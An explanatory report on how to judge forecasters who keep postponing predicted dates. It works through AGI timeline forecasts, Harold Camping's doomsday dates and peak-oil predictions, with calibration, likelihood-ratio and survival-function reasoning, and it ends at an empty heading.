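# Postponed predictions: how to judge a source that keeps moving its date

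## What it means to postpone a predicted date

A postponed prediction is a forecast whose author has replaced its date with a later one. Forecasters have postponed dates for the end of the world, the peak of world oil production and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work) when the original date passed or drew near without the event. When a forecaster postpones what they present as the same event more than once, the result is a rolling postponement. Deciding how much to believe the latest date is harder than it looks, because a run of later and later dates can come from a crank or from a careful forecaster who is learning as time passes.

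A lapse occurs when a predicted date passes without the predicted event. A revision is any change to a predicted date, whether earlier or later, and whether made before or after the date has passed. Every postponement is a revision, but many revisions are made without a lapse, and some move the date earlier.

### Lapses, early revisions and redefined events

In the simplest case, a predicted date passes and the source gives a later one. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus compares the two predictions in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and says that Musk simply pushed back the date. That seems about right, though the predicted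 event also changed a little. Being superhuman at everything digital is arguably harder than being smarter than any one person, so it can reasonably have a later date. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes made an odder replacement in *Join us as we watch the crisis unfolding* (2006). He declared his Thanksgiving 2005 date for peak oil "in error by three weeks" and replaced it with 16 December 2005, which had also already passed.

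A forecaster can also move a date before it arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group's record of his views, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, shows that he moved his date for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. Since 2027 was still almost two years away, nobody could yet know whether the old date was wrong. An observer could judge only whether the evidence of early 2025 justified the change.

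Sometimes a source keeps its date but changes what was supposed to happen on it. The radio preacher Harold Camping had announced the Last Judgment for 21 May 2011. After that day passed, PRI (2011) reported, he called it "an invisible judgment day" and said that the real apocalypse would come on 21 October. A redefinition like this removes the lapse, since no observation could show that an invisible judgment had failed to occur. Real cases often combine redefinition with postponement. According to Live Science's *Mark Your Calendars*, 21 October had always been Camping's date for the end of everything, so he kept both dates and postponed only the visible destruction.

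Forecasters also move dates earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. (The Automated Coder is AI good enough that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts against what happened and found that most of them had been too slow as well. So a reader who knows only that someone has changed an AI forecast can't tell whether the date moved earlier or later.

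A predicted date has been postponed only if the old date and the new one refer to the same event, and often they do not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things that people mean by AI "timelines". They include the building of a system with some given ability, the point at which AI takes over AI research, a point of no return after which human decisions stop mattering, and the physical death of everyone. One person could name 2028 for the first of these and 2045 for the last without having revised anything. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, similarly argues that a forecast of dangerous abilities by 2030 is very different from a forecast that, by then, somebody will deploy them, they will defeat the safeguards and they will wipe out humanity. Each step needs its own argument and has its own date.

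### What a stated date can stand for

Suppose a forecaster gives 2030 as the date of a clearly defined event. If the forecaster is certain, as Camping was, one missed date refutes the forecast. Most forecasters who use probabilities mean something looser.

Some forecasters mean the median date, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, while others mean the modal year, the single year they think most likely. The two can be far apart because many events have an earliest plausible date but no latest one, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and then declines slowly over decades. The invented forecast below has that shape.

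| Year after the forecast | Chance that the event happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% |
| 4 | 9% | 36% |
| 5 | 7% | 43% |
| 6 | 5% | 48% |
| 7 | 4% | 52% |
| 8 to 20 | 28% (about 2% a year) | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The most likely year, or mode, is year 3, since no other year has as much as 13%. The median is year 7, when the cumulative probability that the event has happened passes 50%. The mode therefore comes four years before the median.

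The forecaster gave a 73% probability to year 3 ending without the event, so that is the expected result. The forecaster could consistently have called year 3 the most likely year and also offered to bet at even odds that it would end without the event. A lapsed median is more serious, but less so than people tend to assume, because a good forecaster's median dates should pass without the event about half the time.

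The table also shows how a predicted date can seem to slip when the forecaster has not changed any numbers. If a newspaper prints the modal year in one article and the median in the next, its readers will see a delay of four years. Something close to this happened to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. One of them, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one in five chance of things going at least that quickly. Several newspapers still compared the old modal year with new medians, as the AI Futures Project complained. The project also conceded that it had not reported the old medians very prominently, and having a year in the title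 probably added to the confusion.

The loosest dated statement is that something "could happen by" a date. Davila Montenegro discusses such a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who says that the builders of the technology themselves think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Taken literally, "could" requires only a probability above zero. Research suggests that speakers and listeners interpret such words differently. Juanchich and colleagues describe a task in which people complete a sentence by choosing a value from a range of outcomes. To say what is "possible", they mostly pick the smallest or largest value available. The title of Teigen and Filkukova's *Can > Will* (2013) states that predictions of what can happen are extreme, "but believed to be probable". A speaker who names the early edge of the plausible range may therefore leave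 an audience thinking that the event is likely by then. If the date passes without the event, the audience counts a failed prediction, though the speaker can reasonably disagree.

### Calibration and the likelihood ratio

Whether a missed date should count against a forecaster depends on how much probability the forecaster gave that date and whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable. A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance will happen.

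A psychology experiment illustrates the opposite. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, asked students to advise schools on closing for snow. Some students saw forecasts that gave a chance of six inches or more, ranging from 30% to 60%. The experimenters set the outcomes so that the snow reached six inches in half of the trials at each of those levels. The forecasts look decent on average, with a mean stated chance of 45% against a true rate of 50%. But a "30%" came true as often as a "60%", so the stated chance didn't help students decide which schools to close. This problem shows up only when forecasts are compared with outcomes at each level.

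Checking a person's calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Three dates for one enormous event are too few, so the person's calibration remains unknown unless they have also made enough smaller forecasts to check.

The likelihood ratio can be used with a single outcome. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the forecaster's table is sound or that the event will not happen in any of the years listed. Year 3 then ends without the event. That outcome had a 73% chance according to the table and a 100% chance under the rival hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 100 divided by 73, or about 1.4, in favour of the rival. Multiplying the reader's starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives 1.4 to 1. Belief in the rival hypothesis rises from 50% to about 58%, so the lapse counts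 only slightly against the forecaster.

Suppose instead that the forecaster had predicted the event by the end of year 3 with 95% confidence. The same three uneventful years then had a 5% chance under the forecast, the ratio is 20, and the reader's belief in the rival rises to about 95%. The two cases differ only in what the forecaster said beforehand, so a date without a probability is hard to score.

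Evidence can also count against a forecast when progress comes faster than predicted. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They based this on a report by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by that month. They moved their dates sharply earlier, but how strongly the observation counts against the old model depends on the probability a rival model had given it. The likelihood ratio would favour a rival that had given it 40% by more than ten to one, but would not favour one that had given it 3%.

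### Two opposite errors

It is a mistake to dismiss a source because its date moved. When Kokotajlo's date for AGI slipped to around 2030, Marcus concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that "AGI ain't actually coming in 2027". The slip doesn't support that conclusion, because a median of 2030 leaves substantial probability on earlier years. Marcus had also doubted the scenario from the start for other reasons, chiefly that its reasoning was thin, and those need a separate answer. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They may be wrong, but a reader who had treated the earlier slip as settling the question could not have taken their new estimate into account.

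People make a small version of this mistake with snow forecasts, trusting them less after a revision even when the revision is right. In the last of Burgeno and Joslyn's three experiments, participants saw a Monday and a Tuesday forecast for Wednesday and rated their trust on a six-point scale. When Tuesday's forecast proved exactly right, average trust was 3.70 if Monday's had agreed with it and 3.21 if it had not. Some of that loss is fair, because the change meant that Monday's forecast was wrong, but inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did in all three experiments. An audience that punishes every revision will get fewer revisions and worse forecasts, because forecasters who fear the penalty may withhold what they know. The same article describes a case from Washington State in October 2016. By late on a Friday, the chance of an extreme windstorm was clearly falling, but the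 forecasters did not promptly downgrade the public warning, and heavy criticism followed when the storm turned out weaker than predicted.

The opposite error is to treat each new date as if it were the first. Marcus complains that most of the press does this with Musk, repeating his predictions without checking how the earlier ones turned out. His complaint is well founded on this point, because a reader who sees only "by the end of next year" cannot tell a first forecast from a fifth.

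Forgetting an old weather forecast is nearly harmless. In that same snow experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised people's own estimates by 0.79 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by only 0.13. That is sensible, since newer weather forecasts are usually better and the forecasters have a long public record of hits and misses. A source that predicts AGI or the end of the world has no such record, so its superseded dates are a large part of what anyone can know about its reliability. Mowshowitz writes that "Past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. This is reasonable advice for people who had been too slow to see AI coming, but using it to decide whom to believe about what happens next would mean ignoring most of the data.

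Writing the test down early is one defence against forgetting. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine guessed that people worried about AI would be saying in 2028 that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI was still just around the corner. Valentine proposed that they seriously reconsider if 2028 felt "basically like" mid-2025, but admitted to having no precise definition of that phrase, so people could disagree about whether the test had been met. Still, a vague test set three years ahead is harder to adjust to fit the outcome than one invented after the predicted date has passed.

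### The order of work

Avoiding both errors is mostly a matter of doing things in the right sequence.

1. Record what the source predicted: the event, the date, what the date stood for, the probability if there was one, and the day on which the source said it.
2. Work out how far a sound forecast would have moved anyway over the same period. Without this figure any movement at all can look like guilt, or like open-mindedness, depending on who is looking.
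3. Test the actual series of revisions against that expected movement.
4. Weigh the reason that the source gives for the new date. This comes after the test because a fluent forecaster can find a reason for almost any date, and it is easier to judge the reason once one knows how much movement it has to explain.
5. Form a probability of one's own, in which the source's latest date is one piece of evidence among several.

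## Recording what was predicted, with peak oil as the example

The written record is a table with one row for each statement. Each row lists the event, its predicted date, any probability and the day the forecaster spoke, along with the method and where to find the original words.

Peak oil is a good example to practise on, because geologists have published dated forecasts of it for over a century and the production figures are public. The peak is the point at which oil output, in one country or in the world, reaches its highest rate and begins a lasting decline. People often confuse it with oil running out, and Bentley, in *Global Oil and Gas Depletion*, partly blames that confusion for the forecasters' bad reputation. In the 1970s many people noticed that the world had thirty years' worth of proved reserves (roughly, oil that companies are about to bring to market) and concluded that it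 would run out of oil in thirty years. When it didn't, oil forecasting came to look unreliable. Yet Bentley says that no authoritative body at the time expected even the peak before about 2000. That is slightly too generous, since Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, quotes President Carter telling Americans in April 1977 that world output could probably keep rising for another six or eight years.

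### From an assumed total to a date

Most peak forecasts derive from a method that the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert set out in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) and applied to the United States.

1. Add up past output. By the start of 1956 American wells had produced about 52.5 billion barrels of crude oil, and they were producing 2.42 billion a year.
2. Assume a total that the country will ever produce. Hubbert took another geologist's estimate of 110 billion barrels for the land area, raised it to 130 billion because recent output made it look low, and added 20 billion for the seabed.
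3. Draw a curve of yearly output that starts at zero, ends at zero and has an area beneath it equal to that total of 150 billion.
4. Read off the year of the highest point. If the curve is a symmetrical bell, half the oil has gone by then.

Hubbert's curve peaked in about 1965. He thought it almost impossible to draw the curve very differently, because a third of the oil was already gone, output was still rising, and the curve had to leave room for a long decline. When he assumed that the total was 50 billion barrels higher, the peak moved only to about 1970.

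He drew these curves by hand. Deming notes that Hubbert later based them on a formula, the logistic equation, which lets anyone repeat the exercise. Output in a given year is *k* × *Q* × (1 − *Q*/*U*), where *Q* is the oil produced so far, *U* is the assumed total and *k* is the rate at which output would grow if the total were unlimited. Output peaks when *Q* is half of *U*. The current year's output can be used to calculate *k*, and the peak is then ln(*U*/*Q* − 1) ÷ *k* years away. With 52.5 billion barrels produced so far, output of 2.42 billion a year and an assumed total of 150 billion, *k* is 2.42 ÷ (52.5 × 0.65), or 7.1% a year, and the peak comes 8.7 years after the start of 1956, or later if the assumed total is larger.

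| Assumed US total (billion barrels) | *k* | Year of peak | Output at the peak (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.1% | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 6.3% | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 5.6% | 1983 | 4.2 |

The formula's dates fall within about a year of the 1965 peak Hubbert drew by hand and a couple of years of his 1970 peak. The US Department of the Interior considered a total of 300 billion barrels reasonable in 1956. Doubling the total delays the peak by 19 years. A forecaster who raises the total slightly every few years can therefore keep postponing the date without changing the method, so the record needs to include the assumed total as well as the year.

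For the world as a whole, extra oil delays the peak by less. Adding 100 billion barrels to the total moves the halfway mark by 50 billion, and the world used about 27 billion barrels of crude in 2005, so the delay is under two years. *Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil* (Hallock, Wu and colleagues, 2014) reports the same figure from a much more detailed model of 46 countries. With totals from 1.9 to 3.9 trillion barrels, the model gave peaks from 2004 to 2053. None of its other settings moved the date by more than ten years.

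The expected height of the peak matters too. In 1956 Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels and predicted that output would peak in about 2000 at about 12 billion barrels a year, two and a half times the 1956 rate. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* summarises a later forecast in which he raised the total to about 2,000 billion barrels but predicted an earlier peak, in about 1995. The date was earlier because he now expected output to climb to about 40 billion barrels a year, which would use up even the larger total sooner.

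### The rows

The table below lists the best-known forecasts. In it, "conventional oil" means, roughly, oil that flows from ordinary wells, as opposed to oil from tar sands or shale.

| Statement | Date predicted | Event | Range or probability | Method | Where the words are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David White, US Geological Survey, 1919 | About 1922 | Peak of US output | "Possibly" | Estimate of the oil left | His paper, usually through later quotation |
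| Hubbert, 1956 | About 1965 | Peak of US crude output | About 1970 with a larger total | Curve, 150 billion barrels | His paper |
| Hubbert, 1956 | About 2000 | Peak of world crude output | Sooner if the peak is higher, later if lower | Curve, 1,250 billion | The same paper |
| Hubbert, 1973 | About 2000 | Peak of world crude output | None | Survey of energy resources | Abstract of his article |
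| Hubbert, 1970s | About 1995 | Peak of world oil output | None | Curve, 2,000 billion | A later summary |
| Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, 1998 | Before 2010 | Start of decline in conventional oil | Barring a global recession | Field-by-field database, about 1,800 billion | *Scientific American* |
| Deffeyes, 2001 | 2004 to 2008 | Peak of world crude output | "Probably" within the decade | Hubbert curve | His book, and a review of it |
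| Deffeyes, August 2003 | 2004 | Top of the smoothed curve | 99% | Hubbert curve | Magazine interview, quoted by a critic |
| Deffeyes, January 2004 | 24 November 2005 | Top of the smoothed curve | "A bit silly" to name a day | Hubbert curve | His website, quoted on a blog |
| Deffeyes, February 2006 | 16 December 2005 | The same | None | The same, with 2005 data | His website |
| Campbell's newsletter, July 2007 | 2011 | Peak of all oil | None | Country-by-country model | The newsletter |
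| The same, January 2008 | 2010 | Peak of all oil | None | The same | The newsletter |
| The same, May 2009 | 2008 | Peak of all oil | None | The same | The newsletter |
| Deffeyes, about 2010 | 2005 | Peak of world output, never to be surpassed | Almost certain | Argument from cancelled projects | His book *When Oil Peaked* |

Putting the rows in order shows differences between these forecasters. Hubbert's date for the world hardly moved in twenty years. Hubbert (1973), in *Survey of World Energy Resources*, still put the peak at about 2000, and his only large change was to an earlier date. Campbell's last three dates also moved earlier. Neither man kept postponing the peak, though both were geologists with a bleak outlook who favoured bell curves.

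Deffeyes's 2001 book opens with the modest prediction that world output will "probably reach a peak sometime during this decade", as quoted in Hubbert's Peak's *Current Events* (2005), an enthusiast's blog. In August 2003 he said he was 99% confident that the peak would come in 2004, but by January 2004 he had moved the date to November 2005. The 99% claim damages his credibility more than the famous Thanksgiving date does, because someone properly 99% confident in a date should not need to drop it within six months without dramatic news.

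The event in his rows also needs a careful definition. According to Powering Down's *thanksgiving day peak* (2005), he wrote that "Although it is a bit silly, we can now pick a day" for passing the top of the smooth Hubbert curve. Nobody can observe that point, because it is the midpoint of a line fitted to the data. It shifts when new data arrive, so his Thanksgiving date could move in hindsight. Actual output could also rise above the line without counting against him. When world output jumped by 3.5% in 2004, he attributed this to "normal up-and-down jitter". He may have been right about that year, but a row like this should also include the amount of growth that would be too much to be jitter.

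The method column should also note that outsiders could not repeat Campbell and Laherrère's forecast, because it relied on private data. Campbell says in *Looking back 10 years* that the 1998 article grew out of a study for Petroconsultants, a firm that sold data on individual oil fields. Such data often give a best estimate of what a field holds, whereas official proved reserves can be far higher or lower. Bentley puts British proved reserves at about 5 billion barrels when the best estimate was about 10 billion. Official figures for the big Middle Eastern exporters were too high, because several of them raised their declared reserves hugely in the 1980s to get larger export quotas. The forecasters therefore had good reason to prefer the private figures, but Bentley admits that sceptics who couldn't see them had some justification for complaining.

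### What happened to output

US oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels and fell to 1.8 billion in 2008. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. Output passed the old peak in 2018, with 4.0 billion barrels, and reached 4.5 billion in 2019. Enerdata's *US crude oil production set to reach record 13.8 mb/d in 2026* (2026) puts the full-year record at 13.7 million barrels a day, set in 2025, or about 5 billion barrels that year. The US government forecast slightly more for 2026.

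Hubbert's second curve had the correct peak year, 1970, while the curve he preferred was five years early. For the next 38 years output fell much as he had drawn it. But the United States had produced 239 billion barrels by 2021, well above even his larger total, and Deming calculates that output in 2019 was more than 13 times the figure on Hubbert's preferred curve. Hubbert deserves some credit for getting the date of a peak right, but less than he received for forty years, because the total he used was badly wrong.

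Whether and when world oil output peaked depends on what one counts as oil. Hallock and colleagues found that output began to decline in 2005 under a narrow definition of conventional oil, which leaves out very heavy oil, oil from wells more than 500 metres below the sea surface, and most polar oil. They also used a wider definition from the US Geological Survey, which includes deep-water oil but not tar sands or shale. It added 5.1 million barrels a day in 2008. The US government's count of crude oil was another 2.25 million barrels a day higher. Using a count close to the US government's, Resilience's *World oil production forecast update November 2009* (2009) puts output at 73.72 million barrels a day in 2005 and slightly less in 2008, a plateau rather than a decline. Crude output later rose well above that level, largely because of American shale.

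The widest count is all liquids, which adds fuels such as natural gas liquids and biofuels. It stood at 85.2 million barrels a day in May 2005 and 89.3 million in December 2012, according to Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013). By October 2025 world supply was about 108 million. The figures come from different agencies and aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain a rise of more than 20 million barrels a day since 2005.

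Oil supply fell steeply in 2026, and someone keeping a careless record might have written "peak, 2025". Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's figures. Between March and September, supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. By October it had risen by 5.3 million since August, to 105.4 million, only 2.9 million below the previous October. Supply had fallen because the US-Israeli war with Iran choked off exports from the Gulf. International Business Times' *Saudi Arabia Keeps Increasing Its Oil Production* (2026) reports that OPEC+, the main group of exporting countries, was back to 97% of its pre-war output in November. Depleted oil fields do not recover like that in two months, so the fall was a disruption and is almost no evidence about depletion.

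Supply may never again exceed its 2025 level, but even then, depletion might not be the reason. The agency also says that electric vehicles and better fuel economy are holding back demand for road fuel. Deming cites an old example of a peak caused by demand. Pennsylvania's output of anthracite coal rose and fell along a neat Hubbert curve, yet plenty of the coal is still there because people stopped wanting it. A row for peak oil should therefore state whether the forecaster predicted a peak from any cause or only one caused by geological limits.

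### Did the forecasts fail?

Deming thinks the theory was unsound from the start. Hubbert wrote that output of a finite resource passes through "one or several maxima", and his paper showed two peaks for Illinois, the second much larger because geologists had begun to search with seismographs. He still forecast production for the United States and the world from a single curve. Ohio, his example of an orderly single decline, produced more oil in 2019 than at its peak in the 1890s. Deming also devotes several pages to Hubbert's youthful politics, which may explain why he liked the theory but don't affect whether it was true.

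The energy economist Michael Lynch, whom Deming quotes, also says Hubbert admitted that he had no underlying reason to use a bell curve. The University of Chicago, which has an online version of the model for students, agrees that there is no intrinsic reason for the shape, though Hubbert had seen it in small fields that were exhausted. This seems to be the best of the technical objections. Output must rise from zero and return to zero, but it could do so with a peak in almost any year. The predicted year therefore depends on the bell shape, and the evidence for that shape came from fields that were exhausted before anyone invented a new way to drill.

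In *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later*, the chemist Bardi (2018) defends the forecasters. He concedes that they missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional oil, but says that their theory made correct predictions elsewhere and gave "a valuable warning of difficulties to come". He thinks people rejected it because it clashed with their belief in endless growth. He may be right, but the errors he concedes involve the date and much of the predicted event, which are most of what we can score from a record of predictions.

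Some evidence does support the warning. The economist James Hamilton points out in Econbrowser's *More thoughts on peak oil* that world output rose by only 2.2 million barrels a day between 2005 and 2010, while China's consumption rose by 2.5 million, so the rest of the world had to use less. The energy analyst Daniel Yergin had been more optimistic, writing in 2005 that the capacity to produce oil could grow from 85 to 101 million barrels a day by 2010. Hamilton later compared this figure with actual output at the end of 2012 and found that output was 12 million barrels a day lower. The comparison isn't quite fair, because capacity can exceed output, but Yergin's figure could be right only if an enormous number of wells were idle. A record of the pessimists' predictions should also include those of their critics.

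The other defence is that conventional oil did level off. Laherrère has argued this, and Hallock and colleagues go further and say that it declined from 2005, close to the path their model gave for the lowest assumed total of oil. This is a respectable success for the 1998 article, which was about conventional oil and named the decade. Hallock and colleagues had already used their narrow definition in their original model, published in 2004, so they did not choose it to rescue a failed forecast. But the definition does make success easier. Companies turn to deep water and tar sands when ordinary wells disappoint, so leaving out those sources leaves out most of the growth. The article was probably right about conventional oil, but readers who took it to mean that the world would soon have less fuel were wrong.

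### How a record goes wrong

Yergin's attack on peak oil, which Hamilton quotes, shows how not to record predictions. Yergin says, roughly, that the date of the predicted peak has moved over the years, from Thanksgiving 2005 to some time after 2007, then to 2011, and now to a significant risk before 2020. Only the Thanksgiving date belongs to Deffeyes, and the last phrase comes from a report by the UK Energy Research Centre. People who disagree will produce different dates, and listing those dates from earliest to latest makes it look as if one person kept postponing a prediction. These people did disagree, sometimes sharply. In *Deffeyes comments*, his comments on Deffeyes's book, Laherrère called the book's use of Hubbert curves the real weakness of its analysis.

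Hamilton's reply to Yergin is less convincing. He compares peak oil to mortality, arguing that someone who wrongly predicted your death in 2005, 2007 and 2009 has not shown that you will live for ever. That is true, but one of his readers answered that the forecasters were saying you would die tomorrow, and then next April, not "you're mortal". The reader is right about any forecaster who kept giving new dates. To find out who did, the record needs a separate set of rows for each person.

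One person who did was the oil investor T. Boone Pickens, although he predicted a ceiling on production instead of a date. Peak Oil Debunked's *The Many Wrong Predictions of Ken Deffeyes* (2006) collects his statements. In August 2004 he said the world would never again pump more than 82 million barrels a day. He raised the ceiling to 84 million in May 2005, "84 or 85" in June and 85 in August. In the data Hamilton used, output had already reached 85.2 million in May.

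The same blog is much harder on Deffeyes than the evidence justifies. It lists seven failed predictions. The earliest, for 2000, was a remark that the year "may stand as a blip above the curve", which is hedged and concerns the single highest year, not the smoothed peak. Two others, 2003 and 2004 to 2008, come from one book, in which Deffeyes gave 2003 as the raw result and the range as his actual forecast, according to the review that the blog quotes. The seventh is a margin of error around a date already on the list. That leaves about four failed predictions. The blog does include the 99% quotation, though, which his admirers tend not to mention. An opponent's list is therefore useful for finding quotations, but its count of failed predictions is unreliable.

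Friendly accounts also lose information. A Caltech notice about Deffeyes gives the Thanksgiving date and warns of severe consequences for transport and agriculture, but doesn't indicate that he thought naming a day was silly. Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)* (2016) lists him under 2009, although by then he had been placing the peak in 2005 for years.

Later sources have also miscopied Hubbert's predictions. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that he had predicted a US peak in 1969, "give or take a year", as Campbell and Laherrère had also written. His paper gives two dates, about 1965 and about 1970. The newspaper also dropped the word "conventional" from Campbell and Laherrère's own forecast, although a peak in conventional oil was the only version of the event that later came close to happening. *Hubbert's curve piqued interest*, in the petroleum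 geologists' association magazine AAPG Explorer, says that the larger total moved his peak by about 15 years, from 1965 to the early 1970s, but those dates are less than ten years apart.

A change in what people count can turn a successful prediction into a failure, or the reverse, without anyone noticing. Reason, a libertarian magazine, tested Deffeyes's prediction by comparing 85 million barrels a day in 2005 with 96 million later. Those figures cover petroleum liquids, whereas his book predicted a fall in crude oil. He was wrong about crude too, so the magazine's verdict stands, but it used the wrong numbers. Allowances for bad luck can also shift the predicted event. MIT Technology Review once described a Saudi announcement as "right on schedule" for Hubbert's peak around 2000, after adding three years for the oil embargo of the 1970s. In a 1976 interview that *Hubbert peak theory* cites,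 Hubbert himself had allowed for a delay of perhaps ten years. The record should give his allowance its own row, dated 1976, and put any allowance worked out after 2000 to make the forecast fit in a separate note.

Finally, a peak can be identified only in hindsight. *Oil Expert To Address Theory That Peak Oil Has Arrived* (2005), published the day before Thanksgiving, said that nobody could date the peak until output was clearly falling. MasterResource's *The Return of Peak Oil?* (2009) added that crude output had peaked, dropped and recovered several times in the previous two decades. The question was still open four years after the predicted day, when Resilience's *Thanks for the blessings of oil* (2009) said that Deffeyes "may have been right" and that the figures were too rough to tell. It helps to date the outcome as well as the forecast, and to add new outcomes below the old ones rather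 than overwrite them. In 2008 a fair entry for the United States would have been "peaked in 1970, falling since". Ten years later it needed a second line because output had risen again.

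## How far a sound forecast moves when nothing happens

Even a forecaster who learns nothing new has to move a predicted date later as long as the event doesn't happen. The original forecast gave some probability to the early years, and once those years pass without the event, that probability has to go to later years or to the event never happening.

The chance of meeting a fixed deadline shrinks for the same reason, by an amount that depends on how the forecast spread its probability over time. *Decay Functions*, an undated blog post, compares a 30% chance spread evenly across two years with a 30% chance concentrated in the final month. Suppose six months pass without the event. The evenly spread forecast had put 7.5% on those months, so 22.5% of the remaining 92.5% falls before the deadline, and the chance drops to about 24%. The other forecast stays at 30% because it had put nothing on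 the first six months.

### The new median is the old 75th percentile

Suppose a forecaster's median date arrives without the event, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The new median date can be calculated from the survival function, S(t), the probability that the event has not happened by time t.

1. At the median date, S is 1/2 by definition.
2. When that date lapses, half of the original probability is gone. Doubling the other half makes it add up to 100% again, so the chance of still waiting at some later time t is now 2 × S(t).
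3. The new median is the time at which 2 × S(t) equals 1/2, which means that S(t) is 1/4. The original forecast gave the event a 75% chance of happening by then.

The new median is therefore the old 75th percentile. If that date also passes without the event, the next median is the old 87.5th percentile, then the 93.75th, because each lapse removes half of the remaining probability. This holds for a forecast of any shape. All of these dates follow from the first forecast, so the forecaster can announce each in turn without changing their opinion.

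The movement can be large. The invented forecast near the start of this report had its median in year 7 and a long, thin tail of about 2% a year after that. If year 7 ends without the event, 48% of the original probability is left. Half of that falls by year 19, so the median moves to year 19, which a newspaper would report as a twelve-year delay. The median also moves before year 7 arrives, and after three years without the event it has already gone from year 7 to year 13. If year 19 also passes without the event, the forecaster can't give a new median, because about 90% of the remaining probability is on "later or never".

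The passage of time alone can only push a forecast date later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. An uneventful year could explain some of the 2025 shift, but the 2026 shift must have come from new evidence or a new reading of the old evidence.

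### Three forecasts with the same median

How far a forecast's date should move depends on how its probability is spread over possible dates, which the median alone does not show. Three forecasters could all tell a journalist "ten years" and have very different spreads. The table follows each of them through three lapses, with every date in years from the original forecast.

| Forecast | First median | After one lapse | After two | After three |
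|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution (bell curve), standard deviation 3 years | 10 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| Constant hazard rate | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Heavy tail, S(t) = 10/(10 + t) | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 |

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. It rises steeply under the bell curve. The event has almost no chance of happening in year 1, but after ten quiet years it has about a 26% chance of happening in the next twelve months, and the median remaining wait is about two years. This shape suits a process such as a building project that is running to plan.

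With a constant hazard rate the chance is 6.7% every year. Ten quiet years change nothing, and the median wait is still ten years.

Under the heavy-tailed forecast, the yearly chance falls from about 9% in the first year to under 5% in the eleventh, even though this forecast initially gave the highest chance of an early result. After ten quiet years, the median remaining wait is twenty years, and it grows by a year for each further quiet year.

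Seismologists ask an equivalent question, whether a longer quiet spell on a fault means a longer wait for the next earthquake. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, showed that the answer depends on how quickly the probability of very long intervals falls away. If it falls faster than it would under a constant hazard rate, the expected wait shrinks as time passes, as one would expect given that strain on the fault keeps building. If it falls more slowly, the expected wait grows. Some standard distributions produce both effects. Under the lognormal, for example, the expected wait shrinks at first and grows later.

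Other waits can lengthen too. In *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, Cook considers projects whose completion times follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which a few projects take far longer than the rest. If the exponent is 2, the expected remaining time equals the time already spent, so a project that has taken three years is expected to take three more. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) say a power law fits film takings, because most films earn modest sums and a few earn vastly more. They stress that quantities with other distributions need different predictions.

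A forecaster who claims a heavy tail may be right, but the claim is hard to check. Sornette and Knopoff point out that the answer for long waits depends on intervals longer than anyone has observed, and that adding an upper limit to the distribution can reverse it. It helps if the forecaster gives a reason for the tail beforehand. When a reader asked what another year of data would do, a member of the AI Futures Project said that evidence for longer timelines might leave the group less certain. One reason was that computing power and human labour grow more slowly the further ahead one projects, so the remaining probability is spread over more years. That explanation would justify fairly large postponements later, and the group gave it before needing it.

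### "Always ten years away"

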